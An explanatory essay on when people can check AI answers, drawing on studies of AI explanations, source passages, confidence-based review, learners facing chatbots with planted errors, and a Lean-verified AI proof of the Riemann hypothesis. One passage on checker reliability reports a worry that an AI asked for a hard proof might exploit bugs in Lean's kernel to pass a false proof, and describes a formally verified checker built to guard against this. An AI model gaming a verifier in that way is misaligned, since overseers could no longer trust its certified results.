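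To test the theory against published work, Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from studies in which an AI advised people on decisions. In five of them the explanation let people verify the answer, and only those five showed clear complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together did better than either alone. One was the maze study. Two involved trivia and Wikipedia questions, where a passage from a reliable source can settle the answer, and in the other two people could question the AI about a multiple-choice problem. In 21 of the remaining 24 results, the team did no better than its stronger member. In the last three it did, but so did teams in which people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanation may have contributed nothing.

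Of the 21 failures, 17 used explanations that list the features that counted most in the AI's prediction, such as a defendant's age or certain words in a review. Fok and Weld give the example of a film review that opens with praise for the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI rates the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlights may accurately show what the AI relied on, but the reader still has to read the whole review to find out whether the rating is right. A list of features sometimes exposes a mistake, such as an AI diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But the patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to examine the scan from the beginning.

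According to the theory, it hardly matters whether an explanation describes how the AI reached its answer. A line through a maze is just as useful if the software didn't find the exit by following that line.

The table is weaker evidence for the theory than its perfect fit suggests, because Fok and Weld used their own judgment to decide which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. Questioning an AI about a multiple-choice problem is also a much less obvious way to verify an answer than following a line through a maze. The maze experiments are better evidence because they changed how hard the answer was to check while keeping the task the same.

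The theory covers only decisions about individual cases. Fok and Weld set aside other uses of explanations, such as finding faults in a model, auditing it or learning something new from it. A student who checks 50 highlighted paths will pick 50 correct exits but may be no better at solving the next maze on their own. Verification also can't help much when the outcome depends partly on chance. For example, no one can determine from a defendant's file whether they will offend again.

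Complementary performance is also a stricter standard than net value, because the tenant with the lease may gain from the AI even if she accepts its answer unchecked. Fok and Weld think this kind of reliance is appropriate when, for example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999%.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof came without a paper, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing mathematics in enough detail that a computer can check every step.

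The computer's part of the check is quick. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one program checked the complete proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took about 28 minutes on 80. A person reading one line per second without sleeping would need 197 days to read the proof.

The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Several checkers, some written by outsiders in other programming languages, then accepted the proof.

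In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains why one checker was not enough. Lean relies on a small program called the kernel to approve every proof, and in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in it and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI asked for a difficult proof might exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to, but the worry led him to write con-leche, a checker that comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

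Alessandro Masullo's proposed proof of the same hypothesis is far easier to read than Alpöge's code but far harder to check. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts that Masullo had written 940 pages without AI, and that another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been reading them for months. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the draft on the day of Alpöge's release. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

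### What people still had to read

A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to decide whether the statement means what they think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, checking the statement takes little reading. Mathlib's version, in words, is that for every complex number s, if zeta of s is 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so the excluded values −2(n + 1) correctly begin at −2.

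The same convention can cause mistakes in other statements. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The statement is false if someone types it into Lean for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would still accept it as a statement, but no proof of it would pass, so the mistake would come to light. A mistake that made the theorem easier to prove could go unnoticed, because the altered statement could have a valid proof.

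Some statements take far longer to read. Buzzard describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that rests on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement needs about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all the important definitions. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable.

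People can also assume that a Lean file proves more than it does. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for around 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily have thought so.

A reader no longer has to follow the proof, which draws on large parts of modern number theory, but somebody still has to read Lean and know what the zeta function is. They may also need a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory, and the company had to give him access to one with 96 cores.

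Few people have both the skill and the machine to check the proof, but they only have to do it once. Unlike the ten shopkeepers with the same lease, people who want to use the Riemann hypothesis can rely on the published checks or repeat them. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume the hypothesis is true, and they can now drop that assumption without reading any of the proof.

### A certified truth without an explanation

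After the certification, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", according to press coverage quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026). Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called that figure a joke and put the real length at about 60,000.

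In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be shareable and intelligible and must give people insight, and that AI proofs have done none of this. By their definition, Alpöge's code is not a proof. The definition doesn't make the theorem less certain, but it identifies what the code lacks for anyone who wants to learn why the theorem holds. Lean can check that the formal argument supports the conclusion even if nobody understands the argument.

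Mathematicians began writing reading guides almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated atlas by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the argument into three steps:

1. A hard estimate compares weighted counts of primes with their expected values. On certain long stretches of numbers, starting as far out as one likes, the excess up to x is never much more than the square root of x.
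2. A zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would force a larger excess on some of those stretches, so there is no such zero.
3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line where the real part is 1/2, so there are none on the other side either.

The atlas calls the last two steps well understood. Almost all of the difficulty is in the estimate, which is the part people have made the least progress in reading.

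*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page working guide in the style of classical number theory. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, but it bases that inequality on thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. Rubinstein wrote the guide with the help of three AI systems, so it is itself partly an AI explanation that somebody has to check. The Lean certificate covers the theorem but not the guide, although a reader can compare individual steps in the guide with the certified code.

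That comparison matters because a written proof and a Lean proof of the same result can be different arguments. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof released with the result does not correspond to the written one. A reader who trusted the written proof because of the Lean check would have been relying on a check of a different argument.

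On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a much shorter Lean proof, again written with Claude. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an edition meant for readers has about 300,000. The compact edition passed all of Rubinstein's checks the next day. A team could read code of that length, but it still leaves out what a number theorist would want from a lecture, such as why anyone would try this estimate. Many people want such lectures. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne's talk in Cambridge packed the lecture theatre.

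### The price of asking for something checkable

Few everyday questions can be put into Lean, but a user can often ask for something testable along with the answer. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured the downside of doing this on 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some unstated change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to recolour every plus-shaped yellow cluster light blue.

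The researchers had a Google model, gemini-3.5-flash, solve the puzzles in two ways. In the first, it produced only the finished grid, which gives the user nothing to test. In the second, it had to write a program that carries out the rule. A computer can run that program on the worked examples and check whether it reproduces them before anyone relies on it for the new grid.

The model solved 93 puzzles when it only had to give the answer. The best method that required a program solved 68. Pooling all the methods that used the researchers' own small programming language gives this breakdown:

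| Result | Puzzles |
|---|---|
| Solved both ways | 65 |
| Solved only by answering directly | 28 |
| Solved only with a program | 7 |
| Not solved | 20 |

Requiring a program sometimes helps, as it did with the seven puzzles in the third row. The model never solved those by answering directly, even with twelve attempts at each new grid in each of three runs. Some of the overall loss came from the researchers' programming language. When they added programs in ordinary Python, the number of puzzles solved only by direct answers fell from 28 to 21, and the number solved only by programs rose from 7 to 9.

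For 106 of the 120 puzzles, the model and the search found a program that reproduced every worked example, but at most 68 of those puzzles ended in a correct answer. A program can pass this test and still be wrong, because more than one rule can fit the same examples. The numbers 2, 4, 8 fit doubling, which gives 16 next, but they also fit n² − n + 2, which gives 14.

In the maze, a legal path proves the answer right, while a broken one leaves the question open. The puzzles were the reverse: a program that failed on the examples almost never gave the right answer, but one that passed could easily be wrong. A user who trusted every passing program would have accepted wrong answers on at least 38 puzzles, compared with 27 for a user who accepted every direct answer unchecked. The check did give a warning on the 14 puzzles where no program passed, but for this model, requiring a program lost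 too many correct answers to justify those warnings, unless an undetected error does much more damage than an unsolved puzzle.

The programs also took more computing. One direct attempt at each new grid used about 1.4 calls to the model per puzzle and scored roughly as well as the program methods did with five to ten calls. A system that can test its own programs can save some of this computing by stopping early. The benchmark allows two answers, so the system could stop once it had two passing programs that disagreed about the new grid. With up to 16 calls allowed, this saved 38% of the calls without lowering the score. Stopping at the first passing program saved 73% but solved about ten fewer puzzles.

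The gap between direct answers and programs was wider on a better model, gemini-3.8-flash. With eight attempts each, direct answers scored 110 of 120 and Python programs 73. The model may have seen these public puzzles in training, so it is hard to say how much of the wider gap reflects ability. If it does reflect ability, users of stronger models will give up more correct answers by insisting on something they can test.

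A program can also be useful in other ways. The same researchers rewrote published methods for correcting errors in quantum computers as short, readable programs, which revealed a setting that a standard software package does not offer. Using it made one method 41 times faster, with 27% more errors. Fok and Weld's theory does not cover this kind of discovery, because nobody was deciding whether to accept a particular answer.

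The puzzle experiment had no human readers. The researchers trained software to choose among the candidate programs, but it did not close the gap. A person might do better, since the puzzles' designers chose examples that lead people to agree on the intended rule. Someone who could read the code might quickly see that a program had passed by following the wrong rule, while someone who couldn't would know only that it had passed.

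## Questions about documents: source passages against AI explanations

Answers about documents seldom come with evidence as decisive as a line drawn through a maze, but the reader usually has the document. Someone who asks a language model what a long report recommends can check the answer in the report, and how long that takes depends on how much of it they have to read.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared three kinds of support for this check. They recruited 162 American adults online and showed them answers that an AI had extracted from three science news articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, five per article, on details such as the study's location and main finding. On average, 30% were wrong. The researchers had asked the model for plausible mistakes, then edited them to match the right answers in format and detail.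 In one article, putting out food for predators had cut raids on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that predator sightings had fallen by 70%.

A third of the participants could open the whole article as a searchable PDF. Another third saw the three paragraphs that a standard search formula ranked closest in wording to the answer. The rest read an explanation from a language model that the researchers had prompted to justify the answer, right or wrong.

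| | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Answers judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The calculated rows follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures. If exactly 30% of the answers are wrong, the detection rate is

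d = 1/2 + (share judged correctly − share accepted) / 0.6

Passages cut the time per answer by 28% and explanations by 45%. Neither significantly lowered overall accuracy or confidence, but the groups made different mistakes. People with explanations accepted almost all the correct answers but also more than half of the wrong ones. People with passages caught the most wrong answers but also rejected the most correct ones. On the wrong answers alone, the explanation group did significantly worse than both other groups.

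The explanations also raised people's trust in the AI that extracted the answers. People who saw explanations rated their trust in it at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for people who had the full article. But they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article or the passages.

Irons and colleagues relate this to older research on automation, which found that people tend to stay alert when a machine only gathers information and grow complacent when it also recommends a decision. In Fok and Weld's theory, the reason is simpler, because readers can use a passage to verify the answer but have to verify a model's explanation too.

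The experiment tested explanations under unfavourable conditions. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had prompted that AI to defend the answer. It sometimes explained why the answer was wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations in. A model asked for an honest verdict might have exposed more errors. The result therefore applies better to someone who asks a chatbot to justify its own answer than to someone who asks a second model to look for mistakes. The researchers also excluded articles for which a participant had barely opened the supporting material, so the detection rates cover only cases where participants looked at it.

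Whether passages or explanations are worth more depends on how much harm a missed error does. Suppose redoing a rejected answer takes five minutes. If 30% of answers are wrong, the cost condition favours passages once a missed error does more harm than losing about 10 minutes. If only 10% are wrong and people catch errors and raise false alarms at the same rates, the threshold rises to about 24 minutes, because there are fewer errors to catch and more right answers to reject by mistake. A wrong entry in a medical dataset could easily do more harm than that.

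### Answers pieced together from several places

A reader can check where a study took place by reading one sentence, but a list of threats to an animal may draw on half the article. In an exploratory analysis, Irons and colleagues separated simple answers (the location and the technology used) from answers that listed or summarised several things (the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions).

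For simple answers, the kind of support made no clear difference to accuracy. For answers that weren't simple, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They were also more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. The explanation group accepted far more of these answers than the other two groups, and the passage group accepted the fewest. The three paragraphs shown to the passage group may leave out some of the evidence for an answer, in which case the reader can't tell an invented item from one that appears elsewhere in the article. Participants seem to have rejected the answer when this happened.

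These participants were not wildlife experts, and the researchers had chosen specialised topics so that people would need the support. With the article or the passages, participants still caught 74% to 81% of the errors, which is evidence against the premise that checking an explanation requires the knowledge it was meant to supply. But the articles were written for general readers and contained most of the facts needed. In the emissions experiment, people with the source on screen still missed most of the errors they could catch only by understanding the reporting rules.

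### Fact-checking with passages, explanations or both

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had already found that AI explanations save people time but mislead them when the explanations are wrong. They used GPT-3.5, which is now very old, so its accuracy is a poor guide to that of current systems. Each of the 80 participants judged 20 claims, half of them true, from a collection that people had written to fool other readers. Of the five groups of 16, one got no help, and the other four each got a different kind: ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, an AI explanation with a verdict, AI arguments for both sides, or the paragraphs and the explanation together.

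People judged 74% of claims correctly with the explanation, 73% with the passages and 59% without help. They took 1.01 minutes per claim with the explanation and 2.53 minutes with the passages. If all mistakes are equally serious, the explanation was the better choice, since it gave about the same accuracy in two-fifths of the time. The AI's verdict was right for 78% of the claims, and the problem with the explanation appears when those claims are separated from the rest.

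| Support | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| AI explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help. They also spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and just trusted it.

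Those who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. The model labeled this false, but its explanation was that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers can spot such contradictions without knowing anything about the subject, but the contradictions will presumably become rarer as models improve.

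Showing readers arguments for both sides reduced overreliance because they no longer had a verdict to copy. Their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on claims the AI had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on claims it had got right. Because 78% of the AI's verdicts were right, readers lost about 11 correct judgments per hundred claims and gained about 5. The model's arguments for the wrong side could also be persuasive. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for wins. The argument against it correctly ranked him fifth, but some readers believed the argument in favour, which only repeated that he was third.

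People given both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, slightly longer than with the passages alone, and were not significantly more accurate than with either one by itself.

In everyday use, many people never open the source. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people answers to hard factual questions, half of them wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 83%, while adding links to sources instead lowered it to 68%. But 189 participants never clicked a link. When people clicked, they spent about twice as long on the question and avoided 37% of the wrong answers, compared with 24% when they didn't. They chose when to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

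Putting the evidence on the same screen changes this. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people judged AI verdicts on eight claims, with two source documents one click away. Of those who saw no explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% or 57% of those who saw one, depending on its type. But people who saw explanations did not accept significantly more wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted and discussed the documents, which may have made misreadings easier to spot. Participants could also choose "do more research", so some may have held back from accepting a wrong verdict out of caution, without having found an error.

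Pointing readers to the evidence does not always make their checking more accurate, however. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers in which highlights linked each step to facts in the question. The highlights made them faster and better at confirming right answers (84% with highlights, 79% without), but worse at catching wrong ones.

### Checking only part of the output

Someone with a thousand extracted facts would rather check only the doubtful ones, but to do that safely they need a way to identify them. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much output a reviewer could skip in six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting a fund's terms or reconciling a balance with a list of transactions.

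Four models did the task in three setups. In the plain setup, the model only did the task. In the second, it also had to cite a passage for each item, state its confidence, and decline to answer if the document contained no answer. In the third, it did all of this, then reread its output against the source and made corrections.

The review burden is the share of output that a person has to inspect so that errors in the uninspected part amount to no more than 1% of all items. Ahuja computed it in three steps:

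1. Rank the items by stated confidence, so that the reviewer starts with the least certain.
2. On half of the cases, use the answer key to find the confidence level at which the reviewer can stop.
3. Apply that cut-off to the other half, and count how much output falls below it and how many errors lie above it.

The plain tool states no confidence, so the reviewer can't rank its output and has to inspect all of it. Adding citations and stated confidence cut the share to inspect to 49%, and errors stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations. The calculation uses only the confidence, so this reduction doesn't show that the citations would help a reader. Adding a self-check cut the share further, to 44%, but this version took 2.3 times as long to run as the plain tool and kept errors within the limit in only 16 of 20 configurations.

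If Ahuja had picked the cut-offs after seeing where the errors were, the burden for the plain tool would have looked like 37.5% instead of 100%, which is too low by a factor of about 2.7. A reviewer has to decide what to skip before knowing which output needs no review. For the tool with citations and confidence, the burden was 49% in practice and 40% with hindsight, a factor of about 1.2.

The study involved no human reviewers, and the calculation assumes that a reviewer catches every error in the part they inspect. About 52 items in a thousand were wrong in the setup with citations and confidence. Suppose 10 of those errors are in the half nobody reads, as the limit allows, and 42 are in the other half. A reviewer who catches 81% of the errors they read, like the participants with passages, would miss 8 of the 42, leaving 18 errors in total. One who catches 41%, like the participants with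 explanations, would miss 25, leaving 35. A reviewer who read all thousand items and caught 81% of the errors would still miss 10.

Stated confidence was also a weak guide. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 separates right from wrong perfectly, it scored 0.63 overall and only 0.52 for summaries of real filings, the task closest to explaining a document. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) found a similar problem when small open models answered numerical questions about company filings. On one set of questions, when a model repeated an answer in all eight further attempts, that answer was wrong 15% to 23% of the time. With one of the models, reviewing the 20% of answers it rated least likely to be true would have caught 37% of the errors. Choosing which 20% to review by signals from inside the model would have caught only 45%.

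Records of past corrections can be a better guide. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, used the histories of 136 patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At each change of drugs, a language model had to decide whether a new line of treatment had begun. The researchers estimated the chance that a decision was wrong as

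(e + 4π) / (n + 4)

where n is the number of similar decisions by the model that clinicians have already reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting guess based on how clinicians usually settle such cases. If the starting guess is 20% and clinicians have overturned one decision in six, the estimate is 18%. If they have overturned one in sixty, it falls to about 3%.

Clinicians had already settled all the cases, so the researchers could simulate different orders of review. The aim was to leave no more than 5% of patients with an uncorrected mistake. Clinicians reviewing patients at random would have had to look at 82% of them. Starting with the patients for whom the model's stated confidence was lowest reduced this to 62%, and using the record of corrections reduced it to 45%. Someone who knew in advance which patients had mistakes would have needed to review 30%. The record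 helps because mistakes cluster. Changes involving transplants made up 9% of the decisions but 34% of the mistakes.

A record like this has to be right, and building it takes expert time. Ahuja found an error in one case in the answer key. Two models had lost marks for correct answers, while a third appeared perfect because it made the same mistake as the key. A company that processes thousands of similar documents can spend the time to build and correct such a record, but the tenant has only one lease and no past corrections to consult.

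She might still get an answer with the doubtful parts marked, but *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for marking them, warns that readers may assume somebody has checked the rest. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 18 people checked long answers more efficiently when the software ranked the doubtful parts and suggested what to do about each than when it only showed confidence cues. The researchers first had 12 other people mark whatever seemed uncertain in AI-written texts. Readers who knew a little about a subject could point to particular claims that conflicted with what they knew, while those without the background often doubted the text as a whole.

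## Statistics learners and a chatbot with planted errors

Learners lack background almost by definition, since they ask in order to gain it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested how well learners cope with planted errors, mistakes that researchers deliberately put into AI output to see who notices them.

The researchers built a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and put it in an online course like those on Coursera. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot questions as often as they liked. They could also use an online textbook and search engines throughout. Each chatbot answer had a button below it for reporting problems, and the researchers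 offered a small bonus for using it.

Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that learners had, on average, only about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a control group that encountered none. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability to succeed, a harm that is hard to measure as lost time.

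Suppose, for example, that the chatbot tells a learner to calculate the standard error of a mean by dividing the standard deviation by the sample size, instead of by the square root of the sample size. With a standard deviation of 12 and 36 observations, the learner gets 0.33 instead of 2. Someone who has never calculated a standard error sees nothing odd about 0.33. The learner could catch the mistake by reading one line of the textbook, but otherwise will get every later problem that uses the formula wrong.

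The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in ways that full random assignment would have evened out. The researchers used statistical modelling to estimate the effect of the errors themselves. Small differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of about 35 percentage points.

### Unreported and unnoticed errors

The 15% is a reporting rate, and the detection rate may be higher. A learner may suspect an answer is wrong but not be sure enough to press the button, or may not think the bonus is worth the interruption.

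The practice scores give a rough idea of how many errors people noticed but did not report. The midpoints of the score ranges are 63% without errors and 27.5% with them. If everyone who noticed an error did as well as the control group, and everyone else got every problem wrong, about 44% noticed. If the people who missed the error still got 20% of the problems right, the estimate falls to 17%. More people may have noticed that something was wrong without being able to work out the right answer, but if so, noticing did little to raise their scores.

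The tenant's 15% detection rate in the earlier example came from this experiment. If her rate were 44%, the smallest loss that would justify a 20-minute check would drop from about 1,630 minutes to about 755.

Even 44% is well below what people managed with the articles about threatened animals when they had the source in front of them. Those readers only had to judge each answer, while the statistics learners were trying to solve problems and had to decide for themselves when an answer was worth looking up.

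### Why learners did not check

The researchers found in surveys and interviews that some participants checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already believed. That works for experts, but it fails beginners in the cases where a check would help most:

| What the learner already believes | The chatbot is right | The chatbot is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct thing | No conflict, and no check needed | Conflict, so the learner checks and may catch the error |
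| Nothing yet | No conflict, and no check needed | No conflict, so the error gets through |
| Something mistaken | Conflict, so the learner checks a correct answer | No conflict if the mistakes match, so the error gets through |

A learner with a misconception may still benefit from checking a correct answer, because the textbook could show her that she is wrong. But if the chatbot's answer contains the same misconception, she will become more confident in it.

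Other participants assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Li attributes this to how eloquent and confident chatbots sound. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported its errors more often.

People with less experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. Practice accuracy fell more among women and participants with less prior knowledge of statistics when they met errors. So the people who reported the fewest errors did not necessarily have the largest drops in accuracy. Someone who knows some of a topic may solve the problem correctly without questioning the chatbot's wrong answer, while a beginner has only that answer to rely on.

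### Shorter answers and constant doubt

If confident, wordy answers discourage checking, a chatbot's answers could be shorter or include statements of uncertainty. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried both in another quasi-experimental study of people learning a technical subject, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*.

Learners were better at detecting errors that involved a logical fallacy when the answers were shorter. Like the self-contradictions in the fact-checking experiment, a reader can spot these errors without knowing the subject, and gaps in reasoning are easier to see in a short answer. But learners did not turn to other resources more often. Shortening an answer doesn't make a wrong formula easier to notice, so someone who doesn't know the formula still has to look it up.

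The other chatbot expressed uncertainty in every answer. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on their learning were mixed. The researchers conclude that expressions of doubt need to be more credible, and that learners who stop relying on the chatbot need another way to stay engaged.

A chatbot that hedges everything gives its users no help in deciding which answers to check. If one answer in ten is wrong and all ten come with a warning, the chance that any particular answer is wrong is still 10%. Suppose instead that the chatbot hedged 80% of its wrong answers and only 10% of its right ones. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong would then be

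(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 47%

and a learner could sensibly save her checking for those. This depends on the chatbot having some idea of when it is wrong, and stated confidence was a weak guide to that in Ahuja's financial documents.

A general warning can also lead people to consult the source it warns them about more often. In *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026) gave 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo a program for practising linear equations, in which a cartoon fox called Maddox offered hints. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about the guidance. The rest saw only an instruction to read the messages carefully.

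The warned pupils asked Maddox for more hints than the other pupils did (1.09 per step compared with 0.75), but their error rate and time per step did not differ significantly. They may have wanted a second hint to test the first, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. All the hints were correct, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would have helped anyone catch a mistake.

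### A mathematics tutor that was always wrong

Wrong feedback does not always prevent learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each of which worked on twelve mathematics problems. A language model gave correct feedback to one group, feedback that was wrong half the time to another, and wrong feedback to a third. The fourth group got no feedback. The researchers measured improvement by asking learners the same questions before and after each lesson.

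Learners whose feedback was always right improved significantly, and so did those whose feedback was always wrong. Both groups improved more than the learners without feedback. The group with only wrong feedback spent more time on the problems and was more confused than the group without feedback. In general, people who received more wrong feedback rated it as less accurate, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback.

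Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the mistakes, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder as a result. Earlier research cited by Nagashima and colleagues offers some support, since correcting faulty solutions deepened students' understanding more than studying correct ones alone. But students doing such exercises usually know that the solution is faulty, while the statistics learners mostly did not know that the feedback contained mistakes.

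Other differences may also have contributed. The mathematics learners got feedback after an attempt, so they could compare it with their own answer and had reason to check if the two conflicted. The statistics learners could ask the chatbot before they had an answer. Learners can also test many mathematics answers directly, for example by putting the proposed value of x back into the equation, but they can only check a statistics definition against another source.

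Learners may also find it easier to notice that a tutor is always wrong than that it is sometimes wrong. Once they realise the feedback is worthless, they can ignore it and solve the problem themselves, but if half of it is right, they have to judge each piece. The group with half-wrong feedback did not improve significantly, which fits this explanation, but a significant result in one group and not in another doesn't show that the groups differ. No one has yet tested which of these explanations is right.

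The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues looked at the problems people solved with the faulty answers in front of them, while Steinbach and colleagues looked at improvement over a lesson. A learner who is confused halfway through a lesson can still improve by the end.

### How often tutoring answers are wrong

Planted errors show how people react to a mistake but not how often they will meet one, which varies a great deal. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in a British classroom trial reviewed 3,617 messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's tutoring model, and flagged factual errors in 5 of them (0.1%).

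*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) found a much higher error rate in a subject closer to Li's. Two of the researchers read 2,389 pieces of AI feedback on a mock statistics exam and found errors in 167 (7%). Most of the errors were in feedback on wrong answers. By the study's counts, about 11% of that feedback contained an error, compared with 2.6% of the feedback on right answers. The students who most needed the feedback were therefore about four times as likely to get faulty feedback, and presumably less able to recognise it.

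For a rough estimate of what such error rates would do, suppose a learner meets an error on a fraction p of the problems, and that each error does as much harm as the planted ones did. The learner's expected practice accuracy is then

63% − 35.5p

where 35.5 is the gap between the two groups in percentage points. At an error rate of 7%, accuracy falls by only about 2.5 points. At 11%, it falls by about 4.

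Planted errors can do severe damage when they occur, but the chatbot may still raise a learner's average score, depending on how well she would do without it. Li's study can't settle whether it does, because it compared a chatbot that made errors with one that did not. If a learner would get 50% of the problems right with only the textbook, the chatbot gives her a higher score as long as fewer than about 37% of the problems involve an error. If she would get 60% right, the limit is about 8%.

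### Students who check and students who copy

Practice scores can overstate what students have learned from an AI, because students can copy a correct answer without understanding it. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured learning with an exam taken without AI. They recruited 318 university students for a short course in either game theory or the programming language Python. None had studied the subject before, but all had the mathematics or general programming experience that their course required.

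In each course, the researchers randomly gave two-thirds of the students access to GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The rest worked without AI. Everyone had 40 minutes to study the material, then 20 minutes each for an assignment, a review session and the exam, which all students took without AI.

From the records of the assignment, the researchers placed each of the 212 students with access in one of five groups according to how the student mainly used the AI:

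| Pattern | What the student did | Game theory students | Python students | Exam score compared with the group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Never used the AI | 33 | 5 | About the same |
| Rote adoption | Asked for answers without trying first, and used them | 47 | 28 | No clear gain |
| Active trial | Tried the problem before asking | 47 | 16 | Higher |
| Verification | Checked or questioned the AI's answers | 7 | 5 | Higher |
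| Error correction | Replaced wrong AI answers with right ones | 24 | 0 | Higher |

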